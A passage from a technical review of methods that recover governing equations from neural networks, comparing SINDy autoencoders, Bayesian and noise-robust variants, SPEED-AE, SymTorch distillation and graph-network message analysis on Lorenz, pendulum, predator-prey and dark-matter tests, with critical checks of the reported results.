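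The search could still find $x^2 + xv + v^2$, which would be a correct formula for the neuron. But the formula doesn't show which two quantities the network combined, since $(x + v)^2 - xv$ is the same expression. The scaling removes only a single function applied to the whole expression. If the network instead applies a nonlinear function to each quantity before adding them, as in $h_1(g_1) + h_2(g_2)$, the gradient's direction depends on both $h_1$ and $h_2$, and the search has to find them as well.

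The theorem of Locatello and colleagues implies that nothing in an ordinary autoencoder with several latent variables prevents such mixtures. An iVAE would in principle undo the mixing and leave one unknown function on each variable, a case that gradient matching can handle. Another option is to treat the latent variables as a group. If two neurons hold different mixtures of $g_1$ and $g_2$, their gradients at any point span the same plane as $\nabla g_1$ and $\nabla g_2$. A search could then look for pairs of expressions whose gradients span that plane, although many pairs would fit equally well, including every invertible mixture of the correct pair.

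## Tests in which the autoencoder and the equation are trained together

An autoencoder trained only to reconstruct its input can mix or stretch the latent variables. Champion and colleagues therefore fit the equation of motion during training, so that the loss rises when the latent variables deviate from it. They call this design a SINDy autoencoder.

### How the joint training works

A SINDy model consists of a library $\Theta(z)$ of candidate terms in the latent variables and a table $\Xi$ of their coefficients. Each training step adjusts these coefficients together with the parameters of the encoder $\varphi$ and the decoder $\psi$.

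The data must include the measurements' rates of change, $\dot x$, as well as the measurements. The chain rule then gives the rates of change of the latent variables,

$$\dot z = \nabla\varphi(x)\,\dot x,$$

where $\nabla\varphi(x)$ holds the derivative of each latent variable with respect to each input. The SINDy model's prediction for the same rates is $\Theta(z)\Xi$. The loss has four parts:

$$\lVert x - \psi(z)\rVert_2^2 + \lambda_1 \lVert \dot x - \nabla\psi(z)\,\Theta(z)\Xi \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_2 \lVert \nabla\varphi(x)\,\dot x - \Theta(z)\Xi \rVert_2^2 + \lambda_3 \lVert \Xi \rVert_1$$

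The first term is the reconstruction error. The $\lambda_1$ term passes the predicted latent rates through the decoder and compares the result with the measured rates, and the $\lambda_2$ term compares predicted and measured rates in the latent variables. The last term adds up the sizes of the coefficients, which pushes unneeded ones towards zero.

The rates are checked in both the latent space and the data's own units because the encoder can reduce the latent error just by shrinking the latent variable. Suppose a single measurement decays as $\dot x = -x$, and the current model is $\dot z = -0.9z$, which is 10% too slow. If the encoder computes $z = x/2$, then at $x = 1$ the true latent rate is $-0.5$, the model gives $-0.45$, and the squared error is 0.0025. Shrinking the latent variable to $z = x/100$ cuts the squared error to 0.000001, although the equation is as wrong as before. The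 decoder undoes the shrinking, so the squared error in the data's own units is 0.01 in both cases.

The penalty makes coefficients small but seldom exactly zero, so every 500 epochs (passes through the training data) the program permanently deletes every term whose coefficient is smaller than 0.1. Training ends with 1,000 epochs without the penalty, because the penalty would leave the remaining coefficients too small. The cutoff is somewhat arbitrary, because the coefficient of a product such as $z_1z_2$ depends on the scale of the latent variables and halves if all of them are doubled.

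For each test, Champion and colleagues trained ten networks from different random starts. They then picked the model with the fewest terms, breaking ties by lowest error.

### The Lorenz system in 128 dimensions

For the first test they simulated the Lorenz system, the seven-term convection model that Brunton and colleagues had used for SINDy, from 2,048 starting points. This gave 512,000 samples of its three variables, which they hid in 128 measurements:

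$$x = u_1z_1 + u_2z_2 + u_3z_3 + u_4z_1^3 + u_5z_2^3 + u_6z_3^3.$$

Each $u_i$ is a fixed list of 128 numbers. The autoencoder had three latent variables, and the library held all 20 polynomial terms up to degree three, so there were 60 coefficients. The selected model was

$$\dot z_1 = -10.0z_1 - 10.9z_2, \quad \dot z_2 = -0.9z_2 + 9.6z_1z_3, \quad \dot z_3 = -7.1 - 2.7z_3 - 3.1z_1z_2.$$

It has seven terms, as the true system does, but they are not the same seven. The third equation has a constant that the Lorenz system lacks, and the second has no $z_1$ term. Shifting $z_3$ by a fixed amount repairs both, because the product $z_1z_3$ then throws off a term in $z_1$ while the shift cancels the constant. After this shift and a rescaling of $z_2$ and $z_3$, the model becomes

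$$\dot z_1 = -10.0z_1 + 10.0z_2, \quad \dot z_2 = 27.7z_1 - 0.9z_2 - 5.5z_1z_3, \quad \dot z_3 = -2.7z_3 + 5.5z_1z_2.$$

Multiplying all three variables by 5.5 would turn both 5.5s into 1 and leave the other coefficients alone.

Champion and colleagues chose this change of variables afterwards, knowing the textbook equations, so some of the match comes from that choice. Its four adjustable constants account for the coefficient of $z_2$ in the first equation, the missing constant and the sizes of the two products. With those constants fixed, the other four coefficients (10.0, 27.7, 0.9 and 2.7) are still close to the true 10, 28, 1 and 2.67, so the method did recover the Lorenz system. But someone who had never seen that system would have no reason to prefer the second form, since both have seven terms.

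Only two of the ten runs ended with seven terms, while two ended with ten, one with eleven and five with 15 or more. All ten models left less than 1% of the variance unexplained in both the measurements and their rates of change. The ten-term models had the lowest errors, so selecting by accuracy would have produced the wrong equation, whereas preferring short equations led to the right one.

When simulated forward in time, the selected model stayed within 1% of the true path for the length of a training run, then drifted away, as any slightly inexact model of a chaotic system must. But it kept tracing the Lorenz system's familiar two-lobed shape.

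The test was easier than its 128 dimensions suggest. The six lists $u_i$ are linearly independent, so each true variable is a weighted sum of the measurements, and only the decoder needs the cubes. Champion and colleagues also gave the network exact rates of change, and they list the need for nearly noise-free data as a limitation.

### A spiral wave and a swinging pendulum

The other two tests start from images.

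| | Lorenz | Spiral wave | Pendulum |
|---|---|---|---|
| Inputs | 128 | 10,000 | 2,601 |
| Latent variables | 3 | 2 | 1 |
| Training samples | 512,000 | 8,000 | 50,000 |
| Outcome of ten runs | 2 with seven terms | 9 with two terms | 5 with the true equation |

The spiral wave comes from a reaction-diffusion system, a pair of equations for two quantities that react and spread across a surface. Nine of the ten runs gave a two-term model, and the tenth gave a three-term model. Three of the nine were linear oscillations and six were nonlinear, so the runs disagreed on the type of oscillation, even though their similar term counts make this look like the most reliable result of the three tests. Both kinds had similar errors and predicted the held-out frames.

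The true law describes the whole surface, so there is no known two-variable equation to check these models against. The disagreement probably comes from the data, which cover a single simulation. A steadily turning spiral repeats the same states, so the system follows one closed loop. One encoder can map that loop to a circle on which the system moves at constant speed, which a linear equation describes, while another can produce a different loop with a nonlinear equation. Simulations that start away from the loop might help distinguish between the two equations.

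For the pendulum, Champion and colleagues simulated video of a bright blob swinging from 100 random starting positions, never with enough energy to go over the top. The model had to predict the acceleration $\ddot z$ from terms in $z$ and $\dot z$, and the true equation is $\ddot z = -\sin z$. Five runs found this equation. Another found a linear oscillator, which is just as short, so only its higher error marks it as the worse model. Four others found equations with two terms that fitted worse than the correct models.

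The library restricts the latent variable more here than in the Lorenz test. It contains $\sin z$ but not $\sin(z/2)$, so a latent variable equal to twice the angle would obey an equation that the library cannot express. An exact one-term fit is possible only if $z$ is the angle in radians, apart from its sign and shifts by half-turns. This helps interpretation, but it depends on someone having included the right function in the library.

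### When some variables are never measured

Many experiments measure only some of the variables that matter. In the Lorenz system, for example, the current value of $x$ does not determine what $x$ will do next, so no equation in $x$ alone can be right. Bakarji, Champion and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Governing Equations from Partial Measurements with Deep Delay Autoencoders*, compensate for the missing variables by giving a SINDy autoencoder a list of successive readings of one variable.

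A theorem that Floris Takens proved in 1981 justifies this. If the list is long enough (more than twice as many readings as the system has variables, so at least seven for Lorenz), then under certain conditions the lists trace out a shape that one can smoothly deform into the shape of the full system's motion. The theorem does not specify the deformation, so the autoencoder has to find one that also makes the dynamics simple. Bakarji and colleagues add further terms to the loss, including one that requires the first latent variable to equal the current reading. They introduce it to narrow the search, but it also gives that variable a known meaning and a fixed scale.

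Their method found a six-term model of the Lorenz system from $x$ alone, with one term fewer than the textbook version. This is impressive, but it also reveals a problem with the rule that selected the seven-term model above. That rule would prefer the six-term model to the textbook equations, though a short equation that fits is not necessarily the one a physicist would write down. They also obtained Lorenz-like equations from video of a real chaotic waterwheel, using a single number extracted from each frame.

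### Small and noisy data sets

In *Bayesian autoencoders for data-driven discovery of coordinates, governing equations and fundamental constants*, Gao and Kutz (2022) change how training removes terms from the equation. The usual penalty shrinks every coefficient toward zero, including those of the correct terms. Their "spike-and-slab" prior assumes that each coefficient comes from either a narrow distribution around zero (the term is absent) or a wide one (the term is present). Training keeps updating the probability that each term is present, and strongly shrinks only the coefficients of terms that are probably absent.

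With the settings used for the simulated pendulum and a noise scale of 1, a coefficient of 0.1 has about a 1% probability of belonging to a real term. The probability is 44% for a coefficient of 0.3 and nearly 100% for a coefficient of 1. The training also adds random noise to every step, so the coefficients keep varying across the values that fit the data, and their spread serves as an error estimate.

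On the simulated pendulum, 12 of 15 runs found the right equation, with 1,500 epochs per run. Champion and colleagues had a lower success rate, five of ten runs, but with so few runs, chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in eight.

The more ambitious test used 14 seconds of real video of a swinging rod. Gao and Kutz reduced it to 390 frames of 27 by 24 pixels and estimated the rates of change from the frames. All ten runs with the new prior selected the sine, and the model they report is $\ddot z = -16.06 \sin z$. With the older penalty, seven runs selected $z$ instead and three ended with no terms. Gao and Kutz report a 70% success rate for the older penalty, although none of its runs selected the sine.

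They also derive the strength of gravity from the model and get 9.876 metres per second squared, against the accepted 9.807. Their figure is doubtful because it requires a coefficient of $2g/L$, where $L$ is the rod's length, and they offer no derivation for this. For a weight on a light rod, the coefficient should be $g/L$, which gives $g = 19.75$ with their length of 1.23 metres. For a uniform rod swinging from one end, it should be $3g/2L$, which gives $g = 13.2$. Their second estimate, 8.733 from the runs with $z$, uses $g/L$. The error range of the first estimate, 9.865 to 9.889, also excludes the accepted value, and they call this range slightly overconfident.

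The sine model leaves 8% of the variance in the pixel accelerations unexplained, compared with 21% for the model with $z$, but both leave about 95% of the variance in the latent variable's own acceleration unexplained. The latent variable follows hand-labelled angles only after rescaling, and $\sin z$ is the pendulum's law only if $z$ is the angle without rescaling. The ten consistent runs show that the new prior is stable on this video, but they are weaker evidence that it recovered the physics.

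Ding (2026), in *A Robust SINDy Autoencoder for Noisy Dynamical System Identification*, removes noise from the data before passing them to a SINDy autoencoder. The method estimates the noise in each measurement as a separate unknown while training a small network to model the motion. It subtracts the estimated noise from a measurement, steps the motion forward and backward in time, and adds the estimated noise at each new moment. The results should match the recorded measurements. A penalty keeps the noise estimates small, since otherwise they could absorb the whole signal.

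Ding tested this on a Lorenz path of 30,000 steps with noise of 5%, 10% and 15%. The relative error in the latent rates of change rose from 4.8% to 6.2% and 8.4%. The linear coefficients, next to those of the two earlier Lorenz tests, were:

| Term | True value | Champion and colleagues | Gao and Kutz | Ding (noisy data) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $z_1$ in $\dot z_1$ | −10 | −10.0 | −10.09 | −9.97 |
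| $z_2$ in $\dot z_1$ | 10 | 10.0 | 10.00 | 10.05 |
| $z_1$ in $\dot z_2$ | 28 | 27.7 | 27.09 | 27.51 |
| $z_2$ in $\dot z_2$ | −1 | −0.9 | −0.86 | −0.78 |
| $z_3$ in $\dot z_3$ | −2.67 (Gao and Kutz: −2.7) | −2.7 | −2.71 | −2.71 |

All three models underestimate the same small coefficient, and Ding's is 22% too small. The others are within about 3%.

If these numbers are correct, they remove much of the original method's dependence on clean data, but the evidence is weak. Ding prints one set of equations, does not say how many runs it took, and includes no comparison with an ordinary SINDy autoencoder on the same noisy data. The paper also gives a change of variables that is supposed to bring the equations closer to the textbook form. Its four constants are the same as those of Champion and colleagues, and applying them to Ding's equations reverses the signs of four terms and introduces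 a constant. The listed evaluation code takes the rates of change from the simulation and adds noise to them, which is much easier than estimating them from noisy measurements. The listing for data generation contains only a placeholder.

### How often it works

Counting runs shows how much depends on the random start.

| Test | Runs | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Lorenz, Champion and colleagues | 10 | 2 with seven terms |
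| Simulated pendulum, Champion and colleagues | 10 | 5 with $\sin z$ alone |
| Simulated pendulum, spike-and-slab, Gao and Kutz | 15 | 12 with $\sin z$ alone |
| Real rod, older penalty, Gao and Kutz | 10 | 7 with $z$, 3 with no terms |
| Real rod, spike-and-slab, Gao and Kutz | 10 | 10 with $\sin z$ |

These counts come from the methods' developers, who had tuned the methods for the tests. Gao and Kutz list more than ten settings that users must choose by hand, including the weights in the loss, and warn that bad weights make training unstable.

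Two research groups ran the SINDy autoencoder in 2026 as a baseline for their own methods, and both got worse results from it. In *Discovering interpretable low-dimensional dynamics using maximum entropy*, Chung, Mohan and colleagues (2026) applied it to simulated particles and neurons. It reconstructed the data as well as their own method did, but its latent paths and equations differed qualitatively between random starts. They give no success count, and they used the original settings without tuning them for the new data, so the comparison may be unfair to the SINDy autoencoder.

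Trenta, Massidda and colleagues (2026), in *Identifying ODEs from Unstructured Data with Causal Representation Learning*, report the more detailed test. They estimated the rates of change from the data instead of supplying exact ones, and averaged their error measures for the Lorenz system and a predator-prey model over ten random starts. In the predator-prey model, prey $z_1$ and predators $z_2$ follow

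$$\dot z_1 = 0.67z_1 - 1.33z_1z_2, \qquad \dot z_2 = -z_2 + z_1z_2,$$

and 128 measurements hide them in the same way as in the Lorenz test. Trenta and colleagues translated each recovered model back into the true variables. The SINDy autoencoder's equation for the prey then had nine terms instead of two, and its coefficient for $z_1$ was −1.21, so even the sign was wrong.

The translation handles one variable at a time, so if a latent variable mixes prey and predators, even a correct equation for the mixture will look wrong after translation. The result therefore shows that the autoencoder missed the true variables, but it is weaker evidence of whether the equation fit the variables the autoencoder found.

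Another baseline, which solves its equation forward in time during training, forecast the populations well. But its translated equations had no $z_1z_2$ term, which represents predators eating prey. Good forecasts are therefore poor evidence that a model has the right variables.

Trenta and colleagues also made images of two independent pendulums, each obeying $\ddot z = -\sin z$. The SINDy autoencoder produced only one latent variable that correlated with either of them. For small swings, the latent variables can mix the two angles because $\sin z$ is nearly $z$, so every weighted sum of the angles obeys nearly the same equation as each angle alone. Looking for a short equation therefore cannot separate the angles. Larger swings could in principle separate them, because the weighted sums then no longer obey that equation, but the training did not achieve this.

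Their own method, SPEED-AE, separates the variables before it looks for an equation. It starts with a network trained on extra recordings in which something outside the system occasionally changes one variable, which reveals which parts of the data belong together. A small autoencoder for each variable then stretches it until a short equation fits. For the predator-prey model, the best version recovered all four coefficients to within 0.01. For the pendulums it gave

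$$\ddot z_1 = -0.27z_1 - 0.61\sin(1.05z_1)$$

and almost the same for $z_2$. This is close to $-\sin z_1$ for moderate swings (−0.80 instead of −0.84 at one radian), but near the top of the circle, at three radians, it gives −0.81 instead of −0.14.

They also prove that the shortest equation determines each variable up to a constant factor and a power, provided that the variables are already separate, the equations and the stretching are polynomials, and terms do not happen to cancel. The power matters for the predator-prey model, where replacing $z_1$ with its cube only triples the coefficients in the first equation. For the Lorenz system, only shifts and changes of scale remain undetermined, and Champion and colleagues used these to match the textbook form.

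SPEED-AE uses extra recordings that the SINDy autoencoder lacks, and making those recordings requires someone to intervene in the system. The comparison is therefore better evidence for the value of interventions than for any particular network design.

Equations that must cover several conditions at once seem even harder to learn. *Sparse Identification for bifurcating phenomena in Computational Fluid Dynamics* (2025) applies the SINDy autoencoder to simulated flows whose behaviour changes with the Reynolds number, which measures the strength of inertia relative to friction in a fluid. The equations that covered a range of Reynolds numbers were "not sparse enough and difficult to interpret". For a single flow, linear terms were enough to follow the latent variables to within 1%.

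### What the equation leaves out

These tests show that joint training can recover a readable equation when one exists and the library contains its terms. The Lorenz and pendulum tests met both conditions by design. Real data may not meet them, and the method still returns an equation when the library lacks the right terms.

Joint training also cannot explain an existing network. From the first training step, the equation influences what the encoder computes, so the result is a new network built around a formula. Fidelity has little meaning here because the formula is the model's rule for the latent dynamics, and there is no earlier rule to compare it with. Tan and colleagues, by contrast, distilled their Lorenz network after training it.

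Most of the new network is still as opaque as any other neural network. In the Lorenz test, the encoder that produces the three variables has 10,435 parameters, while the equation has seven coefficients. The pendulum's encoder has 343,425 parameters and produces one variable, which appears in the equation's only sine term. Champion and colleagues expect the equation to remain useful even if the encoder fails on new data, because one can keep the equation's terms and retrain the rest, which is far easier than starting again.

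Chung and colleagues make the way back from the latent variables to the data readable too. Their method, Edwin, has no encoder network, and it describes a changing distribution as

$$p(x, t) \propto e^{-Z(t)\,Y(x)},$$

with one latent variable $Z$ in this simple case. It fits a short formula for how $Z$ changes and another for $Y$. For particles spreading out in a plane, it found that $\dot Z$ is proportional to $-Z^2$ and that $Y$ is about $3.21x_1^2 + 3.35x_2^2$. The second formula makes the distribution a nearly round bell curve and identifies $Z$ as the inverse of its variance, up to a constant. By the first, that variance grows in proportion to time, which is the law of diffusion. All ten random starts gave much the same model. The price is a narrower range of uses, since Edwin needs non-negative data that it can treat as a distribution. Measurements that change sign, such as those in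 the Lorenz test, do not fit that form.

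## Tests in which an already trained network is distilled

Explaining a network that already exists requires fitting formulas to its parts without changing it, which joint training cannot do. SymTorch, a software library by Tan and colleagues, automates this process. They tested it on several networks that model systems with known equations.

### How SymTorch replaces part of a network

SymTorch works on one block of a network at a time. A block can be a layer, a chain of layers, or any other function that turns one list of numbers into another. The procedure has four steps:

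1. The user runs the network on sample data while SymTorch records the block's inputs and outputs.
2. PySR searches for formulas that reproduce the recorded outputs, with a separate search for each output.
3. The user picks a formula from each Pareto front by naming a complexity. If the user names none, SymTorch takes the formula with the highest score.
4. The formulas take the block's place, and the rest of the network can continue training around them.

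The last step works because the formulas are differentiable, so the training algorithm can still calculate how a change in an earlier layer would affect the final output. The formulas stay fixed, and the user can restore the original block at any time.

The user also chooses the operators and may supply precomputed inputs, such as the distance between two particles in place of their coordinates. This can make the search much easier, but it requires the user to know which quantities matter.

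### The Lorenz test

Tan and colleagues set up an easier version of the Lorenz test that Champion and colleagues had used for the SINDy autoencoder. They simulated a single path of 160,000 steps and turned its three variables into ten measurements, each a random weighted sum of the three. They used the first half of the path for training and the second half for testing.

The encoder is a linear map with 33 parameters that reduces the ten measurements to three latent variables. A small network with 4,611 parameters then computes how fast the latent variables change, and a decoder with no parameters of its own reverses the encoder's map. Training minimises the error in the measurements' rates of change, which the simulation supplies exactly. Tan and colleagues kept the encoder linear so that it could not perform part of the small network's computation.

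After training, they distilled the small network, allowing only addition, subtraction and multiplication. They then trained the encoder for another 200 epochs with the formulas in place. The mean squared errors in the rates of change were:

| Model | Training half | Test half |
|---|---|---|
| Original network | 8.22 | 8.18 |
| Formulas | 15.52 | 15.65 |
| Formulas, encoder retrained | 12.51 | 12.66 |

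The formulas nearly double the error, and retraining removes about 40% of the increase. All these errors are small compared with the variance of the rates, which is about 8,600.

Over 200 new runs, however, the formulas predicted better than the network. This could not show up in the test half, which continues the training path and covers nearly the same states. The two columns hardly differ for the same reason. The network probably did worse on the new runs because it is small and uses ReLU units, which make it piecewise linear, so it extrapolates in straight lines outside its training data. The Lorenz equations contain products of variables, which polynomials can represent.

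The formulas thus matched the network imperfectly but were more accurate on new runs. The table compares every model with the true rates, so it doesn't measure fidelity to the network directly. The errors on the test half imply only that the mean squared difference between the formulas and the network is between 1.2 and 46.

### A similar attractor from a different law

With $z_0$, $z_1$ and $z_2$ as the latent variables, the equations that Tan and colleagues found are

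$$\dot z_0 = (11.59 - 0.14z_2)(z_2 - z_0) + (0.82z_1 + 4.16)(0.50z_2 + 0.61z_0 + z_1 + 7.09) - 34.48,$$

$$\dot z_1 = z_0(-0.34z_1 - 4.46) - (z_1 + 0.53)(0.01z_2^2 - 16.31) + 8.72z_2,$$

$$\dot z_2 = \big(z_0 + 48.96 + 0.04z_1(z_1 + z_2) - z_2\big)(18.03 - 0.18z_0) - (11.46 - 0.86z_2)z_1 - 884.58.$$

The equations for the latent variables have 26 terms when multiplied out, while the Lorenz system has seven. The extra terms alone don't make the equations wrong, because each latent variable may be a mixture of the three Lorenz variables, and the equations for such mixtures can have up to 30 terms.

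The second equation contains the cubic term $-0.01z_1z_2^2$, and the third contains $-0.0072z_0z_1^2$ and $-0.0072z_0z_1z_2$. The encoder is linear, and the network can predict all ten measurements only if the latent variables keep all the information in the original three. Each latent variable must then be a weighted sum of the Lorenz variables plus a constant. Its rate of change is the same weighted sum of the Lorenz variables' rates of change, which are quadratic, and rewriting these in terms of the latent variables cannot raise the degree. The exact law for these latent variables is therefore quadratic, and no linear change of coordinates turns the discovered equations into the Lorenz equations.

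The cubic terms have small coefficients but grow quickly with $z_1$ and $z_2$. When both variables are 10, the cubic term in the second equation is $-10$, compared with 163 for the term $16.31z_1$. When both are 30, it is $-270$, compared with 489.

There is a second discrepancy, which does not depend on the small coefficients. The sum

$$\frac{\partial \dot z_0}{\partial z_0} + \frac{\partial \dot z_1}{\partial z_1} + \frac{\partial \dot z_2}{\partial z_2}$$

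gives the rate at which a small cloud of neighbouring states expands or, if negative, shrinks. In the Lorenz system that Tan and colleagues simulated, it is $-13.7$ everywhere, and a linear change of coordinates leaves it the same. In the discovered equations it is about $-10.8$ where all three latent variables are zero, and it rises by about 2.1 for each unit of $z_1$ from there.

Tan and colleagues simulated the equations and transformed the result linearly, which gave a path resembling the two-lobed Lorenz attractor. They conclude that the method finds coordinates in which the dynamics take Lorenz form. This conclusion goes too far, because the training data come from one path that soon settles onto the attractor, which is nearly a two-dimensional surface. Many different equations in three variables can agree closely on such a surface and differ away from it.

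Tan and colleagues also say their search has an advantage over the SINDy autoencoder because it needs no library of terms. In this test the difference was small, because the search's three arithmetic operators can only produce polynomials. Every term in the discovered equations is also in the cubic library that Champion and colleagues used.

### Forces inside a graph network

The idea of distilling a block of a trained network is older than SymTorch, and the best evidence on what makes it work comes from graph networks. Like autoencoders, graph networks pass information through a list of internal numbers, but they are not autoencoders because they do not rebuild their input. The length of that list affects whether anyone can find a formula for the numbers.

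Cranmer, Sanchez-Gonzalez and colleagues, in *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases* (2020), trained graph networks to predict the accelerations of simulated particles. One part of the network, the edge model, computes a list of numbers, called a message, for each pair of particles. A second part, the node model, computes a particle's acceleration from the sum of the messages it receives and the particle's own properties. In Newtonian physics, the forces on a particle also add up, and its acceleration is their sum divided by its mass, so Cranmer and colleagues expected the messages to act like forces.

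They support this with a short argument. Write $N$ for the node model, ignore the particle's mass, and suppose that $N$ gives the right answer for any number of neighbours. With one neighbour, the message $e_1$ must give the force $f_1$, so $N(e_1) = f_1$. With two neighbours,

$$N(e_1 + e_2) = f_1 + f_2 = N(e_1) + N(e_2),$$

so $N$ must be linear in the messages. If a message has as many components as the force, one can also invert $N$, and each component of the message is then a weighted sum of the components of the force.

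Adding the messages removes much of the ambiguity found in autoencoders. An autoencoder can replace a latent variable with its cube, but a graph network cannot do this to its messages, because the sum of the cubes does not determine the sum of the forces. The messages can still be mixtures of the force components, but these are easy to recognise. The argument fails if the messages have 100 components, because $N$ need not depend on most directions and the messages can carry unrelated numbers in those directions.

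To test this, Cranmer and colleagues trained four versions of the network:

- the standard version, with 100 components per message;
- a bottleneck version, with two components in two-dimensional simulations and three in three-dimensional ones;
- an L1 version, with 100 components and a penalty on their size;
- a KL version, with 100 components, random noise and the penalty that variational autoencoders use.

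For springs in two dimensions, the first three versions predicted almost equally well, with errors of 0.047, 0.046 and 0.045. Cranmer and colleagues then tried to express the most active message components as weighted sums of the true force components. The force accounted for essentially all the variance in these message components in the bottleneck and L1 versions, but 3% in the standard version.

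They also ran a symbolic search on the messages for four force laws, each in two and three dimensions. Out of these eight cases, the search recovered the law in none for the standard version, all eight for the bottleneck, six for L1 and four for KL. Both L1 failures involved electric charges. In those cases the messages were almost uncorrelated with the force, even though the L1 network predicted about as well as the bottleneck version.

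The network was a useful intermediate step. When Cranmer and colleagues used the search program to fit an acceleration directly from the properties of all the particles in a six-particle system, it returned a formula that fitted poorly and made no physical sense. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because the searches on the network's messages were also given precomputed distances and displacements, which the formula from the direct search does not use.

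They used the same data to train a version that predicts the total energy as a sum of terms for single particles and for pairs. Each pair contributes a single number by design, so there is no message size to choose. For electric charges, after they dropped terms that do not affect the motion, the search result was $0.0019q_1q_2/r$, which is the correct form of the potential energy.

### The dark-matter formula

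Cranmer and colleagues also applied the method to a problem without a known formula. They used a simulation containing 215,854 halos, which are clumps of dark matter. Dark matter makes up about 85% of the matter in the universe. They trained the network to predict each halo's overdensity $\delta_i$, the relative excess of matter at its location, from the halo's own properties and those of halos within about 150 million light years.

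The network had 100 message components and the L1 penalty. After training, only one component varied noticeably, and the other 99 had standard deviations at least a million times smaller or nearly so. The penalty had thus found the number of useful components without being told. The search then gave

$$\hat\delta_i = C_1 + \frac{e_i}{C_2 + C_3M_i}, \qquad e_i = \sum_{j \neq i} \frac{C_4 + M_j}{C_5 + (C_6\, r_{ij})^{C_7}},$$

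where $M$ is a halo's mass and $r_{ij}$ is the distance between two halos. Cranmer and colleagues refitted the seven constants to the simulation data, because approximating the data with a network and the network with a formula had introduced errors twice. The mean error was 0.088, compared with 0.121 for a formula designed by hand. Another search, without masses, found a similar formula that uses the halos' speeds instead and has an error of 0.120.

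The hand-designed formula adds up the masses of all halos within 20 distance units. In the new formula, a neighbour's weight drops very suddenly with distance, because the fitted exponent $C_7$ is 20.3, according to the appendix of *Discovering Symbolic Models from Deep Learning with Inductive Biases*. A halo 10% inside a certain radius gets about 89% of the full weight, and one 10% outside it gets about 13%. The new formula therefore also mostly adds up mass inside a sphere, but its radius is fitted to the data, while Cranmer and colleagues chose the 20 units themselves. Part of the improvement may come from fitting the radius.

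For the same neighbours, increasing the halo's own mass $M_i$ raises the old formula's prediction but lowers the new formula's. Cranmer and colleagues left the physical interpretation of such differences to later work.

They also held out the densest fifth of the halos, trained the network on the rest, and distilled it again. The search found an equation of the same form, and they refitted its constants to the training halos.

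| Model | Mean error on training data | Mean error on the hidden halos |
|---|---|---|
| Network | 0.063 | 0.142 |
| Formula | 0.081 | 0.089 |

As in the Lorenz test, the formula does worse than the network on familiar data and better on new data. But here only the formula's form comes from the network, while its constants come from the simulation. The result is good evidence that the form generalises, at least within one simulation, but it does not show that a formula with constants taken from the network would do as well.

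### Five kinds of message

Tan and colleagues repeated the particle tests with SymTorch, using four particles in two dimensions. SymTorch's *Symbolic Distillation of GNNs*, a worked example in the library's documentation, lists the four force laws, where $r$ is the distance between two particles and $\hat r$ the direction between them:

- charge: $q_1q_2\,\hat r/r^2$
- $1/r$: $-m_1m_2\,\hat r/r$
- $1/r^2$: $-m_1m_2\,\hat r/r^2$
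- spring: $-(r - 1)\,\hat r$

They trained the four earlier versions of the network and added a fifth, which starts with long messages and gradually switches off the components that vary least until two remain. They then used PySR to search for formulas for the two most important components in each network, with the displacements $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, the distance, the charges and the masses as inputs. Each version had eight components to explain, two for each law.

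| Version | Error, charge | Error, $1/r$ | Error, $1/r^2$ | Error, spring | Correct forms | Of these, with a footnote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard (100) | 18.20 | 0.26 | 24.07 | 0.24 | 4 of 8 | 3 |
| Bottleneck (2) | 19.12 | 0.25 | 25.25 | 0.16 | 8 of 8 | 2 |
| L1 (100) | 18.06 | 0.32 | 21.67 | 0.20 | 6 of 8 | 3 |
| KL (100) | 39.80 | 15.40 | 57.80 | 7.29 | 4 of 8 | 4 |
| Pruned (to 2) | 19.40 | 0.28 | 23.77 | 0.23 | 8 of 8 | 2 |

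The footnotes mark very different defects. In the bottleneck version and all four KL results, one component contains only $\Delta x$ and the other only $\Delta y$. This is harmless because the two components are then the horizontal and vertical parts of the force. In the standard version's spring result, both components contain only $\Delta y$, so the horizontal force must be among the other 98 components. One formula from the pruned version has a small constant added to a distance. The remaining five footnotes mean that at least one component lacks a direction, which is harmless if the other component contains it.

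If a law counts as recovered only when both components have the correct form and together cover both directions, the bottleneck and pruned versions recovered all four laws, the L1 and KL versions recovered two each, and the standard version recovered none. One correct component can be enough to recognise a force law, but someone who did not know the law and got one correct and one incorrect formula could not tell which was correct.

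Prediction error would not have revealed this difference. The errors of the standard and bottleneck versions are within 5% of each other on three of the four laws, and the standard version has slightly lower error on two of them. For springs, the standard and pruned versions have almost equal errors, 0.24 and 0.23, but only the pruned version gives the complete law.

A network can also predict badly and still have readable messages. The KL version's error on springs is 7.29, while the accelerations have a standard deviation of about 7.5, so it does barely better than always guessing the average. Both of its spring components still have the correct form.

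The bottleneck worked for every law in both studies. The KL version recovered the $1/r$ law but not the $1/r^2$ law in 2020, and did the reverse in 2026. Each result appears to come from a single trained network, so the counts for the other versions may depend partly on chance.

Tan and colleagues write that pruning, unlike the bottleneck, does not require knowing the right number of components beforehand. But in the code of SymTorch's *Pruning Demo*, the user sets the final number, which is two. A user who did not know the right number could try several and compare the prediction errors, but the particle tests did not include this. In the dark-matter study, the L1 penalty did determine the number automatically.

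### What the recovered forms leave open

One of the best results is the bottleneck version's formula for a spring message:

$$\left(\frac{1}{r} - 0.9995\right)(1.856\Delta x + 0.886\Delta y) + 0.032.$$

The true spring force has the components $(1/r - 1)\Delta x$ and $(1/r - 1)\Delta y$, so the formula is a mixture of the two, plus a small constant. Tan and colleagues also accept less exact matches. Their examples of success include an L1 message for the $1/r^2$ law,

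$$\frac{m_2(\Delta x + \Delta y + 0.435)}{r^3}.$$

The 0.435 does not belong there. For two particles at distance 1 with equal positive $\Delta x$ and $\Delta y$, it changes the message by about 30%.

This formula also lacks $m_1$, the mass of the particle that receives the message, as do all the recovered formulas for the $1/r$ and $1/r^2$ laws. Tan and colleagues explain that the edge model can output accelerations instead of forces. Dividing the force by $m_1$ cancels that mass, so the node model only has to pass on the sum of the messages. The predictions are the same either way, so training does not determine whether the messages represent forces or accelerations. The spring formula above contains no mass, so in that network the node model must divide by $m_1$. A reader who interpreted every message as a force would be right about springs but would wrongly conclude that gravity does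 not depend on the mass of the object it pulls.

The outcome can also depend on how long the search runs. The documentation's example uses a shorter search than the published tests, and partway through it the leading formulas for a spring message include $\log(r)(\Delta x + 0.71\Delta y)$. The correct factor in place of $\log(r)$ is $1 - 1/r$, up to sign. Both functions are zero at $r = 1$ and have the same slope there, but at $r = 3$, $\log(r)$ is 1.10 and $1 - 1/r$ is 0.67.

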